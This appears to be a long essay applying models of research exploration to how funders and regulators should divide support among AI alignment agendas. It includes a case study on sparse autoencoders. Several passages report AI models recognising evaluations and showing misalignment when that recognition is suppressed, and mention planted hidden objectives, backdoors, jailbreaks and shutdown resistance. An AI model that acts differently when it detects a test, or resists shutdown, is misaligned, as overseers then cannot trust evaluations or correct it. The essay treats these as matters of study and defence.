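In a research community, people also learn from each other's trials. This speeds up learning but creates two problems. Each researcher would rather someone else spent time on the unpromising option, and a misleading result can make everyone give up on it at once. Kitcher's model of the chemists includes only the first problem, because his researchers never change their minds about how promising a method is.

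*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) models a firm trying to learn the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions. Every employee has an opinion, or none, on each question, and the firm has an official view. Employees gradually adopt the official view, which also moves towards the opinions of employees who are right more often than it is. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Pérez Velilla and Werling, 2024), a review of such models, reports that March's firms did better when employees were slow to conform. If everyone conforms at once, no employee is left who is right more often than the official view. March was just as worried about organisations that only explore. They spend resources on experiments without gaining much from them, and end up with "too many undeveloped new ideas".

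*The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) examines problems whose parts interact. For example, a safety plan might score 5 as it stands, 3 with a new monitor, 4 with a new training method and 8 with both. Someone who changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 5. In the model, people copy a contact who has a better solution, and otherwise try small changes of their own. On complex problems, groups that spread information quickly did better in the short run but worse in the long run, because everyone had copied the same decent solution before anyone found a very good one. On simple problems, well-connected groups did best.

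The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied the bandit problem to science. His example in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) has four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, and a new treatment that may be better or worse than the old one. The researchers put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, respectively. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only C and D test the new one, and A and B learn nothing about it from their own work.

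Suppose that the new treatment is better, but C and D both get discouraging results, which has a 16% chance of happening (0.4 × 0.4). A discouraging result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.4/0.6. If everyone hears both results, D's odds fall from 1.94 to 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. The others end up at 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32. All four now favour the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again and they never get the evidence that could correct their mistake.

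If D had not heard about C's result, D would have ended up at 0.56 and run another test.

Zollman then simulated groups of three to ten researchers. In some groups, the researchers were arranged in a ring and each heard only from two neighbours, while in others everybody heard from everybody. The rings settled on the better treatment more often, but the fully connected groups did so much faster. He also tried every possible network of six researchers. All of them succeeded in between 80% and 90% of runs, but the average time to succeed ranged from roughly 200 to 1,400 rounds, so a slightly more reliable network could take much longer.

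In 2010 Zollman named this benefit transient diversity, meaning that a group's approaches stay varied long enough to test the options before the group agrees. Smaldino and colleagues argue that this explains why many things help groups solve problems, including sparse networks, stubborn members and copying errors. All of them take time and either widen the search or delay agreement.

### What happened with stomach ulcers

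Zollman's real-world example was research on stomach ulcers. In the early twentieth century, some doctors blamed ulcers on stomach acid and others on bacteria. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of 1,180 people and reported no bacteria in their stomachs, but he had used a stain that is bad at showing the relevant kind. Research followed other lines for about three decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of ulcers, for which they received a Nobel Prize in 2005. In the usual account, each doctor was reasonable to trust a large and careful study, but because they all trusted it, nobody was left to find the error.

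The timing in this story is probably wrong. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) analysed 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. The string "acid" appears in 145 of them. Only four mention bacteria as a possible cause, three of them in passing. The bacterial explanation had already lost nearly all its supporters. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. Surgeons had an operation that reduced acid and seemed to work, and many doctors had come to suspect stress.

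The search could have missed some papers, since it covered one database and one language, and software had assigned many of the subject labels. Even so, four papers out of 162 is very few. Palmer's study may have helped discourage researchers from reconsidering the bacterial explanation, but it is no longer a good example of one result spreading through a well-connected field. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find another.

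Acid treatments relieved ulcer symptoms, but the ulcers usually came back when treatment stopped. Because the treatments did well on the measure everyone was watching, researchers had little reason to look for another cause. Something similar could happen with an alignment method that makes today's models polite and useful.

### When more variety only causes delay

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with different numbers and found that isolation helped only when the problem was hard. Zollman's two options succeeded 50% and 50.1% of the time, which made them extremely hard to tell apart. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups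 and when each researcher collected more data per round.

The delay caused by isolation, however, grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring reached the right answer in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12% of them. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average, and the fully connected group took 20.

Even a small risk of running out of time is enough to make the ring a very poor choice. If each round carries a 0.1% chance that a dangerous system arrives before the researchers agree, then, based on the average times, the fully connected group has about a 97% chance of reaching the right answer first, compared with about 14% for the ring.

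Rosenstock and colleagues also find it odd to recommend that people share less data when data are scarce. They prefer to let everyone see all the data and have either some researchers keep testing the less popular option or the whole field demand more evidence before dropping one. They examined a related model in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. When the researchers in the model did this 35% of the time, the fully connected group did better than the ring.

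Researchers can also be too stubborn. In his 2010 model, Zollman varied how firmly researchers held their initial beliefs. When beliefs were very firm, the fully connected group became the most reliable, because it took a lot of shared evidence to change anybody's mind. The ring became much less reliable because its members were stubborn and poorly informed, and many groups had still not agreed when the simulation stopped after 10,000 rounds. A few people who will never change their minds can prevent agreement permanently.

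Experiments with human groups give mixed results. Smaldino and colleagues describe a game in which players combine ingredients into ever better potions. None of the fully connected groups got past the dead ends built into the game, but more than half of the partly connected ones did. But in a large study by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, fully connected groups did best, even on complex tasks. Its players kept trying different things although they could see what everyone else was doing. In *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015), an experiment with networks of 16 people, tightly clustered groups gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories.

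Some of the disagreement may come from whether people use their connections to copy or to collaborate. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) presents a model in which people can work together on new solutions as well as copy existing ones. Sparse networks did better when people mostly copied, and dense networks did better when they mostly collaborated. A well-connected group could get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later. For AI safety, this suggests worrying less about how much researchers talk to each other and more about whether they all abandon the same work afterwards.

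### Which ways of keeping variety are acceptable

Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, asked which of the mechanisms that help in these models people should actually use. They oppose encouraging confirmation bias, distrust between groups or ignoring marginalised colleagues, even though all three can prolong variety by stopping people from updating on everything they could know. They also reject limiting communication among scientists, for much the same reasons as Rosenstock and colleagues.

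Teams can work in isolation temporarily as a check on their results. When astronomers made the first image of a black hole with the Event Horizon Telescope, four teams worked separately with different methods before comparing their pictures. Because the teams had not influenced each other, the agreement between their pictures was stronger evidence that the image was accurate. Groups that evaluate the same AI model could easily do this too.

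Wu and O'Connor mainly recommend that research funders put most of their money into the approaches that look best and a smaller amount into the others. This comes close to a simple strategy for bandit problems: play the option that looks best most of the time, and try others less often as evidence builds up. A field can divide the work so that no researcher has to keep switching, but someone then has to spend a career on ideas that will probably fail, so they suggest long-term grants and some form of compensation. Where reviewers cannot agree on which proposals are promising, Wu and O'Connor suggest rejecting the clearly bad ones and choosing among most of the rest by lottery, perhaps with better odds for the favourites.

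Wu and O'Connor also want companies to share more of their research. In one of Wu's models, a small group reads everyone else's results and keeps its own private. That group reaches the truth more often than it would otherwise, because the other researchers have less evidence, spend longer testing different options and publish what they find. The rest of the community gets no such benefit. AI companies could easily do the same, because they can read the academic literature while academics cannot see failed experiments inside the companies. Compulsory sharing might discourage companies from doing the research, so Wu and O'Connor suggest that it could come after a period of exclusive use.

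Finally, they favour recruiting researchers from more varied backgrounds and giving more attention to those their colleagues tend to overlook. They consider this cheap and low-risk, though a funder who only wants to test a neglected approach would do better to fund it directly.

As Wu and O'Connor acknowledge, all these proposals rest on simplified models. The case for funding a few unpopular approaches seems the safest, because it doesn't depend on who talks to whom. Rosenstock and colleagues are sceptical about sparse networks but still accept that good science needs some period of variety.

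How much variety a field needs depends partly on whether the options interact. If they are separate, as in a bandit problem, the only reason to keep testing a weak one is that it might be better than it looks. If they interact, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, an option that everybody correctly believes is weak can still be worth keeping, because it may become valuable in combination with another. Thermal diffusion did so in the Manhattan Project. Alignment methods probably interact a good deal, since developers use several on the same system, and this is a reason to explore longer than one would in a bandit problem.

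### Alignment methods don't pay out after each try

AI safety looks like a field that could settle on one method too early, because few people work on most of its questions and the differences between methods are hard to see. But unlike a slot machine, which shows its payoff after every play, an alignment method can look sound for years and then fail once, irreversibly.

Suppose that a method is equally likely to be sound or to have a hidden flaw, and that a sound method passes every test. If each test has a 10% chance of exposing the flaw, 20 passes in a row reduce the probability of a flaw from 50% to 11%. If each test has only a 0.1% chance of exposing it, the probability is still 49.5% after 20 passes and 27% after 1,000. If the flaw appears only in systems more capable than any that exist, the probability stays at 50% however many tests the method passes.

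The number of trials matters less than whether a flawed method would fail them. A laboratory that repeats the same evaluation on each new model may gather a lot of data but learn almost nothing about the failures it fears most. It would do better to spend the money on tests that a bad method would probably fail, such as trials with a planted backdoor.

If no test can compare the approaches, waiting will not show which is best. Keeping several may still be worthwhile as insurance against one failing, but that depends on whether the others would fail with it. Insurance also has no natural end date. A funder should be clear about whether it is paying for evidence or for insurance, because "we are still learning" is a poor justification for a programme that cannot produce the relevant evidence.

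Irreversible failure also weakens the case for exploring. In the bandit problem, the worst result of trying a bad option is one wasted trial. If the first trial of the untested option might instead end the game for good, then with ten trials left it is worth trying only if the chance of that is below about 6%. Even with unlimited trials, the limit rises only to about 12%, because a longer future increases what the gambler could lose as well as what they could learn. A distant horizon is therefore a good argument for exploring in a laboratory, where failure wastes one trial, but a much weaker one for exploring by releasing systems that nobody could recall.

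Wu and O'Connor discuss a related rule in medicine, under which doctors should enrol patients in a trial only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Unlike patients in a trial, most people affected by a new AI system cannot consent.

Smaldino and colleagues list further assumptions behind the models: people can compare solutions directly, they agree on which is better, and they all want the group to succeed. AI safety researchers often disagree about what would count as success, so keeping several approaches alive may lead to permanent stalemate rather than agreement. Developers also have commercial reasons to prefer some answers.

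### If time may be short

The upper rows of the first table apply to someone who expects dangerous systems soon. If those systems are only three years away, a new line of research that needs five years to produce any results is a bad choice, and the money should go to improving the approach closest to working. Short timelines also favour fast communication and, as with the Air Force's prototypes, testing several options at once.

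But nobody knows how much time is left, and averaging the guesses can be misleading. Suppose there are either three trials left or ten, with equal probability. A gambler who tests the untested option as if there were ten loses only about 0.03 expected successes if there are three, and gains 0.37 if there are ten. Testing is the better bet unless success in the short case matters more than about eleven times as much as success in the long one. Some safety researchers may believe something like this, because a world with little time will have few other protections. For everyone else, uncertainty about timelines is a reason to start some long projects now, as long as they don't take money from work that is needed immediately.

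When timelines are short, people should settle on a standard earlier, but misleading feedback makes an early decision more likely to be wrong. More of the same testing would not make the feedback more reliable. It makes more sense to improve the tests first, and to settle early on things that people could still change later.

### Signs of stopping too early or too late

Fields that explore too little often drop alternatives because of one or two results that nobody has checked by another method. Such a check could have caught the problem with Palmer's stain. According to Radomski and colleagues, earlier researchers had warned that the stain was unsuitable, in a paper that Palmer cited. It is also suspicious if people left an agenda for better pay or publications elsewhere but now speak as if the evidence had ruled it out. Another sign of too little exploration is that all the support for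 the favourite comes from one kind of test, especially one that its own supporters designed.

Testing alternatives for too long can look like healthy debate. The clearest sign that it has gone on too long is that new results no longer change anyone's mind. Each camp runs its own experiments and cites its own papers, and its share of the funding stays the same whatever the experiments find. There may be plenty of pilot studies but hardly any approaches developed far enough to use. The harm is worst outside the laboratory, where people may still rely on a method that most researchers already consider inferior.

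Sometimes the delay is deliberate. Wu and O'Connor recall that the tobacco industry paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. Even accurate research could help the industry by keeping the question open. An AI company could likewise fund study after study of the alternatives as an excuse to avoid an expensive precaution.

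## Dropping an approach, or settling on one with a way back

The simplest way to avoid endless study is to write down, before the results come in, which results would end it. Funders need to know when to stop paying for an approach, and standard-setters, such as regulators or industry bodies, need to know when to require one.

Requiring an approach usually takes more evidence than dropping one. A funder that drops a good approach loses one line of work, which another funder may pick up, while a standard-setter that requires a bad one imposes it on everybody. The exception is a weakest-link problem, where the most careless developer could cause a disaster while the standard-setter waits for proof. The standard-setter may then have to require the best method available and plan to replace it.

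### How Google DeepMind cut back on sparse autoencoders

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, that people cannot read directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable idea. For example, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that always brought up the bridge (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025, *Position*).

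An SAE is trained to rebuild a model's activations accurately while using few features. Neither goal guarantees that the features are the ones the model uses, and nobody has a list of the true features to check against. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, mostly measuring progress by how accurately the SAEs rebuilt activations with a given number of features. The team later conceded in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that its first six months of this work taught it little about whether SAEs could make models readable.

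Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues then tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests, a task with right and wrong answers. Some of the requests were disguised by jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. The team expected a detector built on a few meaningful features to cope well with unfamiliar prompts. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations.

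Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time, even on the unfamiliar set. A detector using a single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. One using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information, since linear probes trained on the activations they rebuilt scored less than 0.3 percentage points lower on familiar prompts but 4 to 5 points lower on unfamiliar ones.

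Smith and colleagues would not have changed their approach because of this result alone. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, had run a broader test on 113 classification tasks. For each task they picked the best of several ordinary classifiers, then checked whether adding SAE classifiers to the options improved the results. An SAE classifier was chosen on 14 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. SAEs also didn't help on average when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were co-authors, so the evidence was not fully independent. But other groups had also found simpler methods better for steering a model's output and for removing dangerous knowledge.

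In March 2025 the team announced that it was lowering the priority of fundamental SAE research, and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. It kept SAEs as a tool, partly because they had helped it find a flaw in its own data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have done well by looking for question marks. The team said it might return to fundamental SAE research if it saw a particularly important and tractable research direction, or significant progress on the method's core problems.

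Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, so the result was not really evidence about SAEs. Smith and colleagues had themselves become less sure that an ideal SAE should win. A member of the team replied that the size of the gap was still a bad sign, and that the decision also rested on other failures and on known defects in the method. Peng and colleagues defended SAEs on different grounds. They argued that researchers had specified the concept in advance in the failed tasks, whereas SAEs are best at finding concepts that nobody thought to specify, such as what makes people click on a headline.

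Work on SAEs has continued. In December 2025 the same DeepMind team released *Gemma Scope 2*, a new collection of SAEs and related tools for the company's Gemma 3 models. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers still call SAEs a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour. But in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features while accounting for 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore score fairly well on the measure that the DeepMind team had spent months improving, even when it has missed most of the features it should find.

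A newer method has done better at discovery. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe activations in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild the activations from those sentences. They asked AI agents to find out why a model with a planted hidden objective was misbehaving. The new method helped the agents find the root cause, even without access to the model's training data, while SAEs did not reliably help.

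This counts against Peng and colleagues' view, because the agents did not know what they were looking for. However, the SAEs in this test were trained only on generic data, and agents in earlier work had succeeded with an SAE trained on the misbehaving model's own data. The new method has faults too, including a tendency to make up details. Kantamneni and Marks, who had disagreed about how to read the SAE results, both co-authored the paper on the new method.

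The decision looks sound so far, mostly because the team cut back on the tools without giving them up. It would have been easier to defend if the team had agreed beforehand what a failure would mean. Smith and colleagues admit they found it unexpectedly hard to judge how much a result on one task should change their minds.

### When to stop paying

A funder could tell a research team in advance that it will stop paying if, at the next review, any of these is true:

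- The approach does not beat the best simple alternative on an agreed task.
- An assumption that it depends on has turned out to be false.
- It adds no protection in cases where an approach the funder already supports fails.
- The agreed time has run out without a result that outsiders can check.

The first test is easy to pass if the alternative is weak. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by Kantamneni and Engels, reports that SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last word or word fragment of each text. The SAE classifiers' win rate rose to 19.6% when they could use the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary classifiers could too. Anyone who had stopped at the second comparison would have reported a promising result. One remedy is to let sceptics choose the alternative and supporters choose the task, which would also have dealt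 with Marks's objection.

Supporters can get around the second criterion by wording the assumption so vaguely that no result could contradict it. A funder can also drop an approach too soon, after one faulty test, so it should ask a second team to check the result with a different method.

The third is easy to misread because a method that makes random mistakes will rarely fail in exactly the same cases as another, so it may look like a useful complement when it is just unreliable. Reviewers should count the dangerous cases that only this method catches, and check that it catches them again on a second run.

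The DeepMind team now aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks. Researchers then look for a task that would test what they have found, and move on if there isn't one. But deadlines encourage people to choose easy tasks. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", while missing real strategic deception.

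A reader's comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes a more basic objection. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their work would change the world, so a funder that demands a clear path to usefulness may reject the most important research. Most slow research does not turn out like Newton's, but some might. A funder could exempt a fixed share of its budget from the deadline, but it would need to name the exempt projects at the start, because otherwise teams whose projects are failing will ask for exemptions too.

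### When to require an approach

A standard-setter first has to ask what claim the evidence supports. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that part of the disagreement about sparse autoencoders comes from treating different claims as one. Showing that a feature is useful for controlling a model does not show that the model uses it in its own computation. In one case they discuss, researchers changed a model's answer by editing its activations, but the edit worked through a pathway that the model had not been using. If such an edit kept working, a regulator could reasonably accept it as a control, but not as proof that anyone understood the model.

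The approach should also have worked on systems from several developers, in tests run by people with no stake in the result, and against attackers who knew how it operated. Developers can game this requirement by offering their easiest systems for testing or by helping to write a test that suits their product. The standard-setter should therefore choose the systems and pay the testers.

Even then, a mandate makes sense only if leaving careless developers alone is likely to do more harm than having everyone share the method's flaws. Industry will supply most of the cost estimates and has a reason to inflate them.

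### How an early lead becomes permanent

A mandate is hard to withdraw partly because approaches improve as people use them. In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies with increasing returns, which become more attractive as more people adopt them. Users gain experience, colleges train staff, and suppliers make compatible parts. This can lead to lock-in, where people keep an early choice because switching has become too costly, even if a better option exists.

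Suppose method A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each further user, while method B starts at 6 and gains 0.3. Each new user compares their current values and chooses A. After 40 users, A is worth 14. B would have been worth 18 with the same number of users, but nobody has used it, so it is still worth 6. At the start, a funder could have compensated early users of B with a total of about 29, after which new users would have chosen B without compensation. After 40 people have chosen A, the compensation needed would total about 111.

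In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan used this theory to explain why light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons, came to dominate nuclear power. The US Navy adopted light water early for its submarines and developed it heavily, so it had a large head start when a civilian market appeared. By the time its rivals were ready, it was entrenched. Yet in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

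Governments heavily shaped this market. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) estimates that the Atomic Energy Commission's research made up about 20% of all US federal research spending just after the war, and that power reactors took around 40% of the commission's research budget on average. Federal protection against accident liability was a further subsidy, though a very uncertain one. These figures show that private buyers were not simply choosing the best machine, but because they cover nuclear power as a whole, they don't show that light water was the wrong choice.

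Researchers still disagree about whether light water was the wrong choice. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) argues that it blocked alternatives that were both safer and cheaper. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* blames the same path dependence for keeping engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. But the rival designs have unimpressive records. Britain built a fleet of advanced gas-cooled reactors, suffered long delays, and then chose light water for its next station, Sizewell B. France also gave up its gas-cooled design for light water. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue more generally that lock-in is a serious failure only if people could have known about a better option that was worth the cost of switching, and they doubt that the famous examples meet this test.

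The poor records of rival reactors don't prove that light water was the better choice, because no rival had as much money or operating experience behind it. Lock-in removes the evidence needed to tell whether the early choice was a mistake. But lock-in isn't always complete. Canada kept building its own heavy-water reactors, which shows that a determined government can keep an alternative going.

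Alignment methods could get locked in the same way. Dung and Mai note that RLHF and its close relatives fit easily into the standard way of training a model, so each improvement to that process makes methods that need a different process less attractive. Kantamneni and Engels saw a small version of this with SAEs. Simpler methods could find the same flaws in datasets, but SAEs were considerably easier to use because good public tools for them already existed.

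### What a second approach is worth

Keeping an alternative in working order gives its owner the option, but not the obligation, to switch to it later. Suppose a laboratory relies on method A and could keep method B ready as a backup. If A fails, B has a 50% chance of working, and if it works, having it ready will save $200 million in delays. Readiness is therefore worth $100 million on average when A fails. If A has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, keeping B ready is worth $5 million that year, so the laboratory should do it if it costs less than that.

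The value of keeping B ready depends heavily on how likely B is to work if A fails. If that chance is only 10%, readiness is worth $1 million a year. It is worth nothing if nobody would notice A's failure in time to switch.

The prospect of new information can justify paying more for B than the first calculation supports. Suppose B costs $6 million a year, and A's yearly chance of failure is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is 5%, so the first calculation says to drop B. But if tests during the coming year will show which figure is right, the laboratory can keep B until then and drop it if the figure is 1%. If the figure is 9%, B is worth $9 million a year, a net gain of $3 million for each further year that A stays in use. Over ten years, paying for one year and then deciding is worth about $7.7 million more than dropping B now, assuming the laboratory could not restart it later.

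That extra value comes entirely from deciding after the tests. If no test could distinguish between the two figures, keeping B would lose money. These sums include only the laboratory's own losses, but people outside it would bear much of the harm from a serious failure. A reserve that is too expensive for a company may therefore still be worth public money.

### What a reserve needs in practice

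Dung and Mai suggest holding some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change. In their example, if resistance to being shut down became a major problem under today's training methods, developers would benefit from being able to switch to a design less prone to it, such as "POST agents", which other researchers have proposed for this purpose.

A method stays in reserve only while there are people who have used it recently and could make it work on a current system before the damage is done, so a published paper is not enough. These people can spend most of their time on something else, as the DeepMind team does, but if all of them leave, the next team will have to rediscover whatever nobody wrote down.

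The code also has to fit current systems. Researchers train an SAE on a particular model's activations, so a collection made for Gemma 2 is not ready for use on Gemma 3. By releasing a new collection for Gemma 3, the DeepMind team in effect kept SAEs usable as a fallback.

How quickly a developer could switch methods depends on when in training the new method is applied. Representation engineering works on an existing model. The long-term plan for Scientist AI involves training new components from scratch, so a developer that turned to it in an emergency might have to wait as long as it takes to build a new model. As far as Dung and Mai know, debate has not yet been tried in leading systems, so it is more a research project than a fallback.

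The best way to check whether the reserve method is ready is a yearly drill, in which a small team could fit it to the newest model, run it against planted faults and record how long the work took. If it took eight months and the developer expects two months' warning, the method is not ready. Dung and Mai think publicly financed projects may be better placed than companies to pursue methods with a high safety tax, and the same is probably true of keeping those methods ready. But a public team would need access to companies' newest models for its drills, which companies may not want to give.

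### Settling on a rule that people can change

Lawmakers and industry bodies can make a rule easier to reverse in several ways. The main difference is what happens if nobody does anything:

| Device | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The rule ends | Opponents only have to block its renewal |
| Scheduled review | The rule stays | Nobody may act on the findings |
| Performance standard | The rule stays, but developers can change methods | Developers or their systems may learn to pass the test |

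Expiry dates do not guarantee that anyone will review the evidence. In 2001 the US Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, then made most of them permanent in 2006. It let the federal ban on assault weapons expire in 2004. Politics strongly influenced both outcomes. Restrictions on lawmaking can also have an expiry date, as in the proposal to have federal law override US state AI laws for three years.

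A scheduled review is safer where a gap in protection would be dangerous, but it needs binding requirements. The law can specify the data that developers must collect from the first day, and require the regulator either to change the rule or to publish its reasons for keeping it.

A performance standard sets a required result, such as catching 99% of planted attacks, and lets developers choose the method. They can use different methods and adopt better ones without waiting for a new law. But the standard works only if the test is reliable. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

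AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on the company's existing tests, largely because it had become much better at recognising them. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later looked for signs of test recognition in the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 and found them in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned that it might be in a test. A performance standard for AI therefore needs regular new tests, and it makes sense to put an expiry date on each test while leaving the duty in place.

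### Delay and lobbying

Critics can fairly say that reversible rules reward waiting. Suppose compliance costs $40 million and a developer sees a 50% chance that the rule will lapse before anyone enforces it. Waiting is then cheaper on average unless the penalty for complying late exceeds $40 million. Lobbyists can also time their spending to the expiry date, and the companies that must pay to comply usually have more money than the people the rule protects.

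Permanent rules attract lobbying too, perhaps more of it before they pass because more is at stake. Permanence therefore shouldn't be expected to solve the problem, but expiry dates can still do harm. Lawmakers can make it less rewarding to wait for a rule to expire by enforcing it from the first day. They can also make the expiry date matter less by letting strong evidence reopen the rule early, for instance if independent testers repeatedly defeat the required method.

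Legislators can also have a stricter rule take effect when the current one expires. Companies that want lighter requirements then have to help produce a replacement, whereas if the rule simply lapsed, they would only have to block its renewal. The stricter rule must still be tolerable, because a deadlocked legislature may leave it in force for years.

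## Spreading research across alignment agendas

The case for variety is strongest in research, where a failed project usually costs only money and anyone can copy a success. But even when there are many agendas, one of them may have nearly all the money. A funder therefore needs to measure this concentration before deciding whether to pay for more variety.

### Counting agendas by their size

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by the total gives an effective number of firms, and the same sum works for agendas:

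effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + ... + *s*ₙ²)

Each *s* is one agenda's share of the money or people. Four agendas with 25% each count as four. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the squared shares add up to 0.52, so the four count as only about 1.9 (1 / 0.52).

Even 1.9 is too high if some of the agendas share failure modes. If the largest agenda and one of the small ones always fail together, they count as one agenda with 80% of the money, and the effective number drops to 1.5. To account for partial overlap, each pair of agendas adds to the sum of squared shares twice the product of their shares, multiplied by how far they fail together (from 0 for never to 1 for always). With an overlap of 0.5 between every pair, the four agendas count as 1.3. A table of failure modes like Dung and Mai's can supply rough overlaps.

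A higher effective number isn't always better, since ten equally funded but hopeless ideas would score 10. Under Kitcher's formula, the best split of 100 researchers between two independent agendas with ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 has an effective number of 1.8. If the weaker agenda's ceiling is only 0.05, the effective number of the best split falls to 1.2. The measure is most useful for tracking a field over time, or for checking a funder's belief that its portfolio is varied.

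### Who pays

Coefficient Giving dominates philanthropic funding. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest of grantmakers, lists about $554 million of giving in 2025, of which around $400 million (72%) came from Coefficient Giving. Known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, it gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The effective number of funders in 2025 was therefore 1.8. The digest's forecasts for 2026 are $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which would raise the effective number to a little under 2.7. Many of these figures are guesses. For example, the Longview figure is double what it added in the first half of the year.

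Some of the funders also share donors. Lightcone Commons started in 2026, and its first donors included Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

When alignment research depends on a few donors, losing one can hurt many agendas at once, even if those donors fund a wide range of work. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a database of events, organisations and grants from 2005 to June 2026, records that the FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million at its launch in 2022. The fund had paid out $18.7 million in named AI safety grants when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed that November. Some recipients then had to give money back, and agendas lost this funding regardless of their scientific merits.

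Sorting the money by agenda is harder. Three sources give very different totals for Open Philanthropy's giving in 2024:

- Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $168 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training people and supporting organisations.
- *A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives about $28 million for technical safety.
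- Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* gives around $12 million for technical alignment and oversight. (Open Philanthropy was the publication's main funder.)

All three totals could be right, because they count different things. Someone looking for underfunded agendas could still reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they used.

Some of the more striking findings in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* may also reflect which data its compiler could find. It concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but it itemises only $335 million in grants from all funders for 2024 to mid-2026, less than the digest's estimate for Coefficient Giving in 2025 alone. It lists only $1.04 million in grants for interpretability, against $96.7 million for evaluations (tests of what models can and will do). A million dollars would pay only a handful of researchers,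 yet more than a hundred people work on interpretability. Companies and investors evidently pay most of them: Anthropic has a large team, and the interpretability start-up Goodfire has raised $50 million.

### Who does the work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. Its list of organisations gives this breakdown:

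| Category | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 210 | 34% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 16% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 13% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Eleven others | 60 | 10% |

The eleven small categories include some of the most distinctive ideas. AI control has 11 people, agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents) has 8, and provably safe AI has 1.

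The 17 categories have an effective number of 5.0, but this depends heavily on the grouping. Counting each organisation under "miscellaneous" as a separate agenda raises the number to about 10. Grouping by assumption lowers it. Roughly 550 of the people work in categories that rely mainly on experiments with current models, and if all of them are betting that the results will carry over to much more capable systems, the effective number is only 1.3.

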